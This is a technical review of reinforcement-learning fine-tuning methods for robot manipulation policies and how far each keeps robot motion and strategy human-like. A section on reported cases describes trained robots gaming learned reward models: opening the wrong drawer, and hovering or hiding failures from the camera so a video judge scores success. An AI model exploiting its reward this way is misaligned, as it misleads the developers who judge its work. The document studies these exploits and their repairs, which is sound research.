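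### Choosing a diffusion policy's noise

A diffusion policy normally starts each action from random noise. In DSRL, which Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in 2025, a small network learns to choose the noise instead. As *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) explains, the network takes the current situation as input and outputs a noise vector, the frozen diffusion policy turns that vector into an action, and the network is updated based on the result. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) formalizes this by treating the noise as the learner's action and the frozen policy as part of its environment.

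Suppose, for example, that the noise is a single number from a standard normal distribution. The clone takes a cup by the handle if the number is below 1.28 and by the rim if it is above, so it uses the handle 90% of the time. A network that always sets the noise to 2 makes the robot take the rim every time. The clone already made each of these movements, but the robot's usual grip has changed from the handle to the rim. A grip that the clone used once in a thousand attempts could become standard in the same way.

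DSRL should not be able to produce a movement that the frozen policy could never produce. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) derives this limit for a related method that nudges the action during denoising. Any sequence of actions with zero probability under the frozen policy keeps zero probability, and choosing the noise, as DSRL does, gives access to the same actions. The limit may still allow movements unlike anything a person demonstrated, because the noise comes from a normal distribution, which can produce any number. A value as high as 6 turns up only about once in a billion draws, so cloning barely trains the policy to handle it. The same paper found that shifting an action noticeably through the noise often requires a value that the policy rarely draws. *LoRN* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping the learned noise close to the typical size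 of ordinary samples.

Common implementations also repeat the same noise across a whole sequence of actions. In one experiment by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the DSRL network generated 32 numbers and used them 50 times. Ordinary sampling would draw all 1,600 independently and practically never produce such a pattern. The frozen policy evidently still works with this noise, since the robot succeeded about as often as with the company's own method, but the input is different in kind from what the policy received during cloning.

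DSRL reduces success slightly on some tasks and substantially on others. Yu and colleagues found that it reached 95–99% final success on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations, about the same as the alternatives. On closing a box, it reached 66%, compared with 94% for Policy Decorator. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *X-NavDP*, argue that freezing the policy is the problem in navigation, because a robot trained only to move towards its goal can't learn to back out of a dead end. They perturbed the robot's routes, sometimes reversing their direction, and let reinforcement change the policy. Success in difficult real-world layouts rose from 10% to 65%, though this comparison is with an earlier policy, not DSRL.

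The demonstrations came from a planning program that knew the whole map, so they lacked a manoeuvre that people make all the time. Someone who meets another person in a narrow corridor, for example, may step back to let them pass. If the demonstrations never include this, freezing the policy preserves the omission too.

### Adjusting a compressed internal layer

Yu and colleagues' own method, ZPRL, acts earlier in the frozen policy, at the point where its summary of the camera image becomes the input for generating movements. Before reinforcement starts, they train an encoder that compresses this summary to a short code, usually of 8 to 32 numbers, and a decoder that expands it again. The code has to retain enough information to predict the demonstrated actions. During practice, a small network adds a perturbation to it:

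new code = old code + λ × perturbation

The frozen decoder and generator then turn the new code into a movement. The robot acts roughly as if it saw a slightly different scene. For example, if the clone tends to grasp too far left, the network can learn a perturbation that has the same effect as moving the object to the right.

The perturbation has to stay small. On Square, a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, final success was 98% with λ = 0.2 but 74% with λ = 0.5, because the larger perturbation gave the decoder codes unlike those it was trained on. Yu and colleagues recommend starting with perturbations about 10–20% as large as the code. They found that the robot's actions before and after practice largely overlapped, but that it used them in different situations. The method therefore preserves much of the way the robot moves, but not its timing. Timing matters because even an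 ordinary human movement, such as opening the fingers, can drop a cup if it happens a second too early.

The smoothness test on Square used the same 150 starting layouts for every policy. The clone had learned from 100 human demonstrations. Jerk is averaged over successful attempts only.

| Policy | Success | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| Policy Decorator | 90.7% | 32.3 |
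| Policy Decorator with a smoothing filter | 90.0% | 27.5 |
| Policy Decorator with strong smoothness training | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| ZPRL | 98.7% | 19.7 |

ZPRL had the highest success and much less jerk than plain residual learning. Filtering the residual actions afterwards helped only slightly, and training strongly for smoothness lowered success by 17 points. But ZPRL still had twice the clone's jerk. Some of that difference could come from speed, since moving 25% faster along the same path would double the jerk. The clone's successes also probably came from easier layouts, which may require fewer abrupt adjustments.

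The clearest real-robot comparison of Policy Decorator and ZPRL comes from a task in which an arm places half an orange on a juicer. Both methods started from the same policy, which Yu and colleagues had cloned from 100 demonstrations recorded with a virtual-reality headset. After training, the arm made 20 attempts with each method, without a smoothing filter. Mean jerk was 87.8 m/s³ with Policy Decorator and 46.3 m/s³ with ZPRL, a difference almost seven times its standard error. Speed doesn't explain the difference, because both averaged 0.09 m/s.

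That is strong evidence about these two trained policies but weaker evidence about the methods, because each method had only one training run. There is also no figure for the clone, so it's unclear how much of the original smoothness ZPRL kept. Both values include sensor noise, which the calculation amplifies when it uses unsmoothed positions. They also aren't comparable with the much lower values in studies that measured jerk differently.

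In another task, flipping an egg with a spatula, Policy Decorator jittered so much that Yu and colleagues had to filter its movements to avoid frequent failures. ZPRL needed no filter, but it learned to push the spatula only a few centimetres under the egg. That was enough for the rigid model egg used in training but unreliable with a soft real egg, and success fell to 50%. The frozen policy kept the movement smooth, but it did not ensure that the robot pushed the spatula as far under the egg as a cook would.

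### Editing a VLA's proposals

Physical Intelligence's own method imposes a looser restriction. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, froze a large VLA and trained a small network to edit its proposals. The network receives a compressed summary of the VLA's internal state, which gives the method its name, along with the state of the robot's body and the VLA's next 10 proposed actions. Those actions cover a fifth of a second. The network outputs its own 10 actions, a, and training minimises

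−Q(a) + β × ‖a − ã‖²

where ã is the VLA's proposal and Q(a) is the predicted future reward. The second term works much like a KL penalty, as the squared difference did for Jung and colleagues' walking robot. To stop the network from simply copying the VLA, Xu and colleagues hid the proposal from it in half of the training samples.

They also restricted reinforcement to the hardest part of each task, such as inserting a plug. That part lasted 5 to 20 seconds in tasks of 30 to 120 seconds, and the VLA did the rest on its own. This is a simple way to protect human-likeness in most of a task, provided the reinforced part leaves the robot and the objects in positions from which the VLA can continue normally.

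The restriction improved performance. Xu and colleagues tested the method on plugging in an Ethernet cable, removing one component at a time. Performance fell most without the penalty, because the network then had to search through every possible movement. With the penalty, the robot plugged in the cable at least twice as fast as the VLA alone and just as reliably. DSRL was about as reliable but gained much less speed. Half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every teleoperated demonstration.

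The penalty did not preserve the demonstrated strategy, however. The VLA often touched the port, backed off, realigned the plug and tried again. The trained robot pushed the plug straight in, and if it caught, kept pressing and wiggled it. None of the demonstrations showed this. Because the penalty depends on squared distance, a 1 mm wiggle incurs only a hundredth of the penalty of a 1 cm shift. A robot can therefore adopt a new strategy with little penalty if the strategy consists of small movements.

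Xu and colleagues present the wiggle as evidence that the method can go beyond human strategies. But people who plug in a cable by hand often wiggle it. The demonstrations may have lacked the wiggle because of the teleoperation equipment, since an operator who can't feel the plug has good reason to back off and look again. If so, the robot moved away from its data and towards ordinary human behaviour. Testing this would require recordings of people doing the task by hand, which the experiment did not include.

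### Changing only the speed

*SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the cloned policy's movements unchanged and trains a second policy to choose how fast to play them back. The cloned policy predicts a sequence of joint positions. At speed 2, the robot moves to every second position, and at fractional speeds it interpolates between positions. The reward combines task success with a bonus that grows with the square of the speed.

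On six tasks, half of them on real robots, the method was more than 2.4 times faster than the clone. The learned speed varied within a task to suit the movement. In one test, the robot opened a container, poured almonds into it and put the can back. It moved quickly while opening the lid, slowed down to pour, then sped up again, and finished in 200 steps instead of 500. Speeding up every movement equally caused more failures than the learned speeds did at the same average speed, especially in tasks with swinging or pouring. Even the learned speeds sometimes lowered the success rate on the real robots, perhaps because Yuan and colleagues stopped training early.

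This design preserves the robot's strategy better than the others do. The robot still opens the lid before it picks up the can, and its joints receive nearly the same path of commands. But following a path 2.5 times faster multiplies the jerk by 2.5³, or about 16, and at high speed a real arm may lag behind its commands and cut corners.

The arm's pace may still become more human, as with other arms trained on slow teleoperated demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues note that putting a velcro shoe on a foot takes more than 22 seconds by teleoperation, while a person needs less than 5.

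Pauses are a harder case. If the clone holds out a cup for two seconds, playback at speed 4 cuts this to half a second, unless the clone detects that nobody has taken the cup and predicts more waiting. The speed policy would learn to slow down during the pause only if letting go of the cup early counted as a failure.

### Choosing from segments of human movement

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) restrict reinforcement specifically to make behaviour human-like. Their method, macro action quantisation, cuts human demonstrations into short overlapping segments (nine steps works best). A network learns to represent these segments with a limited set of codes, and a decoder turns a code and the current situation into a movement that a person might make there. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to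 choose among the codes. The robot carries out the whole segment before choosing again, so it can't shake its hand at every step unless people did so in the demonstrations.

They tested this on four tasks with a simulated hand, using 25 human demonstrations of each. The agents did not start from a cloned policy, so the experiment compares reinforcement with and without the restriction and doesn't measure drift during fine-tuning. The table gives results for RLPD, the strongest of the three algorithms they tried. A similarity of 1 means the agent's path resembles the human recordings as closely as those recordings resemble each other, and 0 means it is no closer to them than a random agent's path.

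| Task | Success, free | Success, restricted | Similarity, free | Similarity, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 96% | 93% | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Hammering a nail | 100% | 56% | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| Twirling a pen | 62% | 42% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Moving a ball | 14% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Average | 68% | 52% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

On the door task, the restriction made the agent far more human-like with almost no reduction in success. The restricted agent gripped the handle, turned it and pulled, whereas the unrestricted one had pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling the door, never holding it properly. On the hammering task, success fell from 100% to 56%. With the two weaker algorithms, the restriction raised average success, probably because choosing among a limited number of sensible movements is easier than searching through all possible ones.

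Human judges also found the restricted agent more human-like. Guo and colleagues showed 19 people pairs of videos, one of a person's demonstration and one of an agent, and asked which was human. People chose the restricted agent 39% of the time and the unrestricted one 24%, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell. With about 76 judgements per agent, that gap is only about two standard errors. The similarity scores are also uncertain, because they rest on the tenth of the demonstrations kept out of training, which is only two or three per task. Still, the restricted agent did better on both measures, and the improvement on the door task is large.

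Plain behaviour cloning averaged a similarity of only 0.16, and judges mistook it for human as rarely as they did the free agent. It succeeded in just 11% of attempts, and a hand that fails to grasp a door handle soon departs from the human path. Reinforcement over human segments produced more human-like behaviour than imitation did because it combined the segments into attempts that worked.

### Exploring near the demonstrations

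Other methods let reinforcement change the policy itself but start the search close to human behaviour. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO; Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) treats every denoising step as a decision. Each step adds random variation of a known size, so the algorithm can calculate the step's probability and raise it when the finished action earns a reward. Developers can freeze the early denoising steps and train only the last few. A limit on each update keeps the new policy close to the previous one, but no term in the training objective pulls it back towards the policy learned by imitation.

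Ren and colleagues examined the first round of exploration in a simple task where the demonstrations showed two routes for an arm to take past a group of obstacles. DPPO's attempts stayed near those routes because each denoising step adds noise but also pushes the action back towards the demonstrated ones. A policy that added ordinary bell-curve noise to its actions scattered more widely. When the researchers then rewarded only the upper route, training shifted the policy to that route. Training that explores near the demonstrations can therefore preserve the way an arm moves while eliminating one of the strategies people used. Yang, Wei and colleagues found something similar with their diffusion policy, which was smooth but repetitive.

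A furniture-assembly test shows why realistic motion can matter for success. Ren and colleagues trained policies in simulation from 50 human demonstrations, then ran each one 20 times on a real robot:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve policy | 88% | 0% |
| Bell-curve policy with an imitation term | 53% | 50% |
| DPPO | not compared here | 80% |

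The bell-curve policy's movements were violent and jittery on the real robot. Adding an imitation term kept the policy closer to the clone. This lowered its score in simulation by 35 points but raised its success rate on the real robot from zero to one half. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that exploring near the demonstrations can also limit a robot's performance. They suspect this happened in one lamp-assembly task, where DPPO did slightly worse than the bell-curve policy.

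Sohal and colleagues see distance from the cloned policy as an advantage. DPPO uses one estimate of how well an action turned out to evaluate all the denoising steps that produced it. Their method, DIA, also estimates how promising each partly denoised action is, so it can identify which steps improved or worsened the result. On the simulated transport task, DIA succeeded about as often as DPPO (91% compared with 90%), but its total reward was 23% higher. On a harder lamp-assembly task, success rose from 35% to 47%.

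The DIA paper reports that the method can move farther from the pretrained behaviour than earlier methods, which lets it find more efficient strategies. Some of these strategies are new sequences of steps that appeared separately in the demonstrations. In one simulated kitchen task with incomplete demonstrations, DIA finished an average of 3.71 out of four jobs, compared with 3.00 for DPPO.

If people usually do the four jobs in a different order, the new sequences could make the robot seem less human even when each step looks natural, as the handwriting ratings suggest. But if no operator demonstrated all four jobs in a row, the data contain no human order for the robot to depart from.

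### What the limits guarantee

| What reinforcement can change | What stays fixed about motion | What stays fixed about strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded correction to each action | The distance of each command from the clone's, but not the path or the smoothness | Nothing over a long task |
| The noise (DSRL) | Each sequence of actions is one the clone could produce, if the noise stays ordinary | No new movements, but a rare strategy can become the usual one |
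| An internal code (ZPRL) | Nothing strictly, though tests found less jerk than with corrections | Nothing strictly, though the range of actions changed little |
| Edits to a VLA's proposals (RL token) | Nothing strictly, because the penalty only discourages large edits | Nothing |
| Playback speed (SpeedTuning) | The commanded path, approximately | The order of steps |
| The choice of human segments | The style of each short segment, if the decoder works well | Nothing beyond the length of one segment |

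DPPO and DIA are not in the table because they don't fix anything permanently.

None of these designs guarantees that a robot will keep to convention. One convention is to let go of an object only once the other person has a firm grip, and every design gives the reward some control over when the robot moves or which movement it chooses. If the operator let go early in one demonstration out of fifty, DSRL could make early release the robot's normal handover. Apart from a few trials in which someone disturbed the objects, none of the experiments had a person receiving an object or sharing the workspace, so it is unknown whether the robots would have behaved considerately.

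How much these limits reduce success depends mostly on whether the clone already has the skills the task requires. ZPRL had the highest success and moderate jerk on Square, and the RL token worked best with its penalty, because those clones could already do the right thing some of the time. When a skill is missing, a strict limit prevents the robot from learning it. Yu and colleagues give the example of a robot that inserts banknotes into a wallet but can't flatten bent ones. They recommend adding demonstrations of the missing skill before freezing the policy.

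The same approach could help preserve human-likeness. With a frozen policy, most of what the robot can later do comes from its demonstrations. Removing careless handovers from the data therefore makes it harder for reinforcement to select them, although the clone may still produce some by mistake. A developer could also vary the limit with the situation, as Jung and colleagues did with their weighted penalty for a walking robot. The limit might allow almost no correction when someone is within reach and a larger one when the robot works alone.

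## Reported cases of unusual strategies after fine-tuning

A success rate or an average jerk may not reveal that a robot has started doing its task in a completely different way. Researchers usually notice such changes by watching videos. Some are legitimate shortcuts, in which the robot achieves what its developers wanted in a way they didn't expect, such as pushing a can to the right spot instead of lifting it. Others are exploits, in which the robot earns a high reward without achieving what they wanted, because the reward measures the wrong thing or measures it badly. For example, a robot might open the wrong drawer and still get a high score.

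The distinction depends on what the developers wanted, which the reward may only partly express. Suppose they wanted the robot to move the can and leave everything else alone, but the reward depends only on where the can ends up. A push that also knocks over a glass then counts as a success in training, although the developers would call it a failure if they saw it. Behaviour with either label may or may not be human-like, because people take shortcuts and also open the wrong drawer.

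One clear video is enough to show that a fine-tuned robot can use an unusual strategy, but not how often it does. Published examples are a biased sample, because researchers have no unusual strategy to report when a robot's behavior doesn't change. To show that reinforcement caused the change, researchers also need to know how often the robot used the strategy before fine-tuning and, ideally, what happens under a different reward.

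### A can pushed instead of lifted

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For a task that required moving a can next to a pot, the policy first trained on 1,000 demonstrations, all of which showed the robot grasping the can, carrying it over and putting it down. The policy was then trained by reinforcement learning in 1,000 simulated scenes. Afterwards, the robot pushed the can across the table to the pot without grasping it. Success in unseen scenes rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. The researchers call this behaviour "pushcut", for push-driven shortcut, and also saw it in a task where the robot had to place one object beside another.

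Several training choices gave the robot room to find the push. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, however the robot got there. The researchers also removed the KL penalty, partly because it might limit exploration, and raised the sampling temperature during practice from 1.0 to 1.6. Temperature controls how random the policy's choices are. At temperature T, the probability of an action is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at a temperature of 1. If the policy has two options and one of them has a probability of 0.1%, then at T = 1.6 that option's probability is

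0.001^(1/1.6) / (0.001^(1/1.6) + 0.999^(1/1.6)) ≈ 1.3%

The rare option is now 13 times as common. A strategy that depends on two such choices becomes about 170 times as common, so a robot can find it by chance even if the clone would almost never use it in normal operation.

Li and colleagues point out that successful grasps and pushes earn the same reward, which leaves the robot free to explore. That explains why training allowed pushing, but not why the robot came to prefer it. Their algorithm, a form of GRPO, learns by comparing attempts at the same scene, so when a grasp and a push both succeed, training reinforces neither much more than the other. It favors pushing when pushing works in scenes where grasping fails, and the clone failed in 72% of its attempts.

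Speed may have helped too. Each attempt has a step limit, so a robot that fumbles its first grasp may run out of time. The training formula also averages over the actions in each attempt, which reinforces each action in a short success more than each action in a long one.

It's unclear whether a KL penalty would have prevented the push. Li and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty, but they used different tasks, LIBERO's long ones, and didn't examine the robot's strategies. Without the penalty, success was slightly higher and training took about 10% less time. Even with a weak penalty, the closed-form optimal policy would mostly use a more successful strategy.

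When the researchers skipped the demonstrations for this task, the policy's success rate was 0%, and it stayed there after reinforcement because there were no successes to reinforce. Likewise, the policy must have pushed the can to the target in at least one practice attempt before training could make pushing more common. A failed grasp that happened to knock the can towards the pot could have been enough.

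### How often did the robot push?

Neither the conference paper nor the first version of *SimpleVLA-RL*, from September 2025, reports how often the robot pushed. Both illustrate the behaviour only with pictures of a grasp before fine-tuning and a push afterwards. Counting pushes in the test scenes before and after training would have answered the question with little effort.

The success rates are compatible with the robot pushing in nearly half of its attempts or in very few. If grasping still worked 28.1% of the time and pushing always worked, the robot would have to push in 46% of attempts to reach 61.2% overall. If fine-tuning had also improved grasping to 60%, pushing in 3% of attempts would be enough. An improvement that large without a new strategy is plausible, because success rose from 10.1% to 64.1% in a task that required lifting a pot, where pushing can't help. Success rose less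 in the two tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another, where pushing also appeared, from 37.5% to 45.3% and from 28.7% to 37.5%.

The demonstrations probably came from a program rather than from people, since RoboTwin 2.0 describes itself as a data generator. The push therefore clearly shows that the robot's strategy drifted from the demonstrations, but not that it drifted from human behaviour. A person may well slide a can to move it a short way across a table, so the fine-tuned robot could be more human-like in this respect than the version trained only by imitation.

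### When a push matters

According to *Learning Goal-Oriented Non-Prehensile Pushing in Cluttered Scenes* (2022), robot developers prefer pushing in tight spaces and for fragile objects, which a gripper might damage, and it may also be quicker over short distances. In a cluttered scene, however, the robot has to keep the pushed object away from everything else.

Pushing a closed can on an empty table is harmless. The same push may tip over an open can of soup or break a glass between the can and the pot, and in those cases it is no longer a legitimate shortcut. A reward could require the can to stay upright and other objects to stay in place, provided the developers think of these cases in advance.

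Pushing the can instead of lifting it creates another problem when someone is nearby, even if nothing breaks. A person who has watched the robot pick up cans all week expects it to grip and lift the can. They might rest a hand on the table between the can and the pot, where a lifted can would pass over it but a pushed can would hit it. Pushing also breaks a convention here, although the robot reaches its goal and may move as smoothly as before.

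It is also unknown whether the push works on real cans, which tip and slide differently from simulated ones. Li and colleagues tested other fine-tuned policies on real robots, with tasks such as stacking bowls and picking up a bottle, but not the can task.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The evidence for an exploit is much better. Luo and colleagues gave a simulated robot the task of opening the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer fell short of that and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

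The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability that the robot succeeded from eight video frames and the written instruction. With such models, developers don't have to design a reward for each task or label thousands of attempts by hand. For comparison, other training runs used a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, or the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. All runs started from the same cloned diffusion policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Each run then included 5,040 practice attempts. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

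| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase in wrong-object failures is within the margins of error, which are 3 to 5 points, but the increases under the two reward models exceed them. Wrong-object failures rose in all five runs with Robometer and all three with RoboReward-8B. The starting policy, task and training algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

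The effect carried over to a physical robot arm, which ran the policies without further training. The starting policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of 120 trials. The rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its exact size is uncertain.

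A robot that opens the wrong drawer violates convention, because people expect it to act on the object they named. Its motion may still look ordinary, since the arm pulls a handle either way. Someone standing at the cabinet may find this a worse surprise than a robot that fumbles at the handle and gives up.

### Why the usual checks missed it

A careful developer might check that the reward model distinguishes successes from failures, then check whether the success rate rises during training. Both checks gave good results here.

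A common measure for the first check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored a respectable 0.850. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and these were easy to recognise. Against them, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, it was only 0.539. The overall figure is the weighted average:

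(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.850

Robometer's scores seem to depend on whether a drawer has opened, but not on which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

Success rose because Robometer still scored successes above average. They averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. According to the closed-form optimum, light training makes any outcome that scores above average more common, so both outcomes grew at the expense of the other failures. A second set of runs shows this directly by comparing the same test scenes before and after training. Other failures became successes in 302 cases and wrong-object failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became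 successes.

### Amplified, not invented

Before reinforcement training, the cloned policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one in seven attempts in simulation and one in twelve on the physical arm. Reinforcement training made this mistake more common.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues kept a diffusion policy frozen and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. DSRL works similarly but with a wider range of noise. The frozen policy had already received some training against learned rewards, so it was not a product of imitation alone. In one run with Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. With true completion as the reward, the same frozen policy had 54 successes and 1 wrong-object failure. Restricting a robot to movements it already makes therefore gives little protection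 if the reward favours the wrong ones. The Robometer run also shows that under stronger training the highest-scoring behaviour takes over, even at the expense of success.

The exploit can depend on how the scene is arranged. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, training raised stacks with the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. With the cubes' positions swapped, training reduced them from 18% to zero. A developer who tested only the second arrangement would have concluded that the reward worked well.

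Luo and colleagues predicted both stacking results before training. To make a prediction, they run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts that these could replace. They compare wrong-object attempts with all other attempts in the drawer task and with correct stacks in the stacking task. The predictions held in all nine studies, but in two of them the researchers made the predictions only after training.

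The check takes few resources compared with a training run, but it covers only outcomes that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. It would probably have missed the can-pushing if the clone almost never pushed at its normal sampling temperature.

### Putting the other drawer back

The repair removes the credit a robot gets for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the state of the scene, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the video frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames showed the upper drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still closed, so there was little progress to reward.

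The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. On the physical arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate of policies trained on the original Robometer reward, and both succeeded about equally often.

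Two controls help explain why this worked. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back still amplified the failures, so the method worked because of the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

Gentler training would only have slowed the increase in wrong-object failures. These failures grew with KL distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, though policies trained on sound rewards ended about equally far from the starting policy without developing them.

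The repair needs a simulator that can reset objects and redraw the scene, so it can't be used when a robot practises in a real kitchen, though a policy trained in simulation can still run there. The repair also doesn't affect how the robot handles the right object. A robot would get as much reward as before for pushing the correct can or slamming the correct drawer open.

### Looking successful on camera

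Reward models can also score a nearly finished task as finished. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the reward comes from a model that reasons about video and estimates progress at each moment. When the researchers trained a variant of this model without realistic failed attempts, robots learned to exploit it by hovering near the target, lining up with it, or hiding the failure from the camera. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025, made similar errors as judges, such as scoring a blocked view as a lifted object. The robots started from random movements, not human-like ones, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning erodes human-likeness.

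The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. False reports of success by the judge were the main cause of 42% of failures with GPT-5 and 38% with Gemini 3 Pro, but only 9% with SOLE-R1. Because these are shares of failures, they don't show how often each judge made mistakes. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

A robot trained on demonstrations could develop the same habits. Cloned policies often fail by stopping just short of a handle or closing the gripper beside an object. If a reward model scores these attempts higher than other failures, fine-tuning can make them more common, as it did with the wrong drawer. This could especially confuse a bystander, because a gripper hovering beside a handle looks as if it's about to pull.

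Schroeder and colleagues used their reward to steer one pretrained VLA towards a particular goal when the instruction was ambiguous. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, but this figure doesn't measure changes in the robot's style.

Both groups attribute the exploits partly to the videos used to train reward models. The SOLE-R1 experiments show that including realistic failures in the training data makes a model harder to fool. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

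### Cases that fit neither label

Several experiments from earlier sections also produced behaviours absent from the starting policy or its demonstrations. The table categorises them along with the can and drawer cases.

| Behaviour after fine-tuning | Did it achieve the goal? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a can instead of lifting it | Yes, in simulation | Shortcut |
| Wiggling a plug into its port | Yes, and faster than before | Shortcut |
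| Pushing a drawer shut without locating the handle first | Yes, in simulation | Shortcut |
| Walking with narrower steps | Yes in training, but the robot tripped elsewhere | Unclear |
| Sliding a spatula only slightly under an egg | Yes with a rigid egg, but only half the time with a soft one | Unclear |
| Opening the wrong drawer | No | Exploit |

The wrong drawer differs from the other rows in that the starting policy already opened it fairly often.

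The narrow steps and the shallow spatula both succeeded by the standards of their training. Videos from training would have looked fine, so developers need to watch the robot in the conditions it will meet in use. The original behaviour had a safety margin in the distance between the feet or the depth of the spatula, and training removed it because it earned no reward. People often keep similar margins, which an observer may not notice until they are gone.

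These examples may make new strategies look more common than they are. Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026), in *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, state that reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained policy typically refines what the policy already does, unless the reward explicitly encourages new goals. They offer this as background to their method, not as a result they tested.

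Yu and colleagues' method deliberately searches for unusual behaviour. It steers a diffusion policy towards actions that the policy rarely produces, repairs the movements with a separate optimiser, and retrains the policy on the ones that succeed. Steering raised the share of action sequences that they count as rare but still plausible from about 5% with ordinary sampling to 59%. The search found new ways to grip a can and unusual orderings of a series of kitchen tasks.

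A cloned policy can therefore contain many strategies that it rarely uses. Pushing the can was probably a rare strategy that earned more reward than the usual one, and the high temperature made it easier to find. A lower temperature would make finding such strategies less likely, but it might reduce success. On LIBERO's long tasks, Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 1.6 increased success by about 15 points.

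## Robots that learn from their failures in real use

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and short laboratory trials. Developers who want to put robots to work also train policies on physical robots, for hours or days at a time, on tasks that customers might pay for. People reset the scene, judge the results and sometimes take over the controls when the robot goes wrong. These takeovers add new human data during the second stage of training, which could keep a policy closer to human behaviour, but the developers' stated aims are reliability and speed.

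### Turning attempts and corrections into training data

The shirt-folding robots of Amin and colleagues belong to Physical Intelligence, which named the VLA π\*0.6 and the training method RECAP. The company presented both at the 2026 conference Robotics: Science and Systems. It also used RECAP to train robots to make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. As with the shirts, in each round the robot practises and people judge its attempts. The value network, which predicts the number of steps left until success, then helps label actions as positive or negative, and the company retrains the VLA on the labelled actions.

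For the espresso, box and varied laundry tasks, an expert operator also watches some attempts and takes over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake. These corrections are added to the training data alongside the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value network predicts.

The fixed label protects corrections from the time penalty. An operator who backs off and realigns a part may take longer than the network predicted, which could make a calculated label negative. Amin and colleagues chose the fixed label while acknowledging that operators don't always act optimally.

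For espresso, Amin and colleagues needed only one round of practice, with 414 attempts by the robot alone and 429 with corrections. For boxes, each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections, and throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. On espresso and on a varied pile of laundry, the robot's own practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least about 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The system made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The success rates also partly measure speed, because a box counted only if the robot finished it within 10 minutes, and most failures on that task came from running out of time.

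### Why labelled imitation limits change

RECAP may keep a policy closer to its past behaviour than direct reward maximisation would, because the policy still imitates recorded actions, favouring those with the positive label. In any one situation, Bayes' rule gives

p(action | positive) = p(action) × p(positive | action) / p(positive)

Since p(positive | action) can't exceed 1, no action can become more than 1/p(positive) times as common as it was in the data, whereas direct reward maximisation has no such limit. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive, which limits the increase to a factor of 2.5. A move that made up 3% of the recorded actions could rise to at most 7.5% in one round.

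This protection is incomplete. The 40% is an average over all situations, so the limit is looser in situations where few actions count as positive. Increases can also build up over several rounds, although the original demonstrations stay in the data and slow this down. The limit doesn't apply to decreases, and the probability of an action that always gets the negative label falls to zero, so a courteous pause that never speeds up the task could disappear in a single round.

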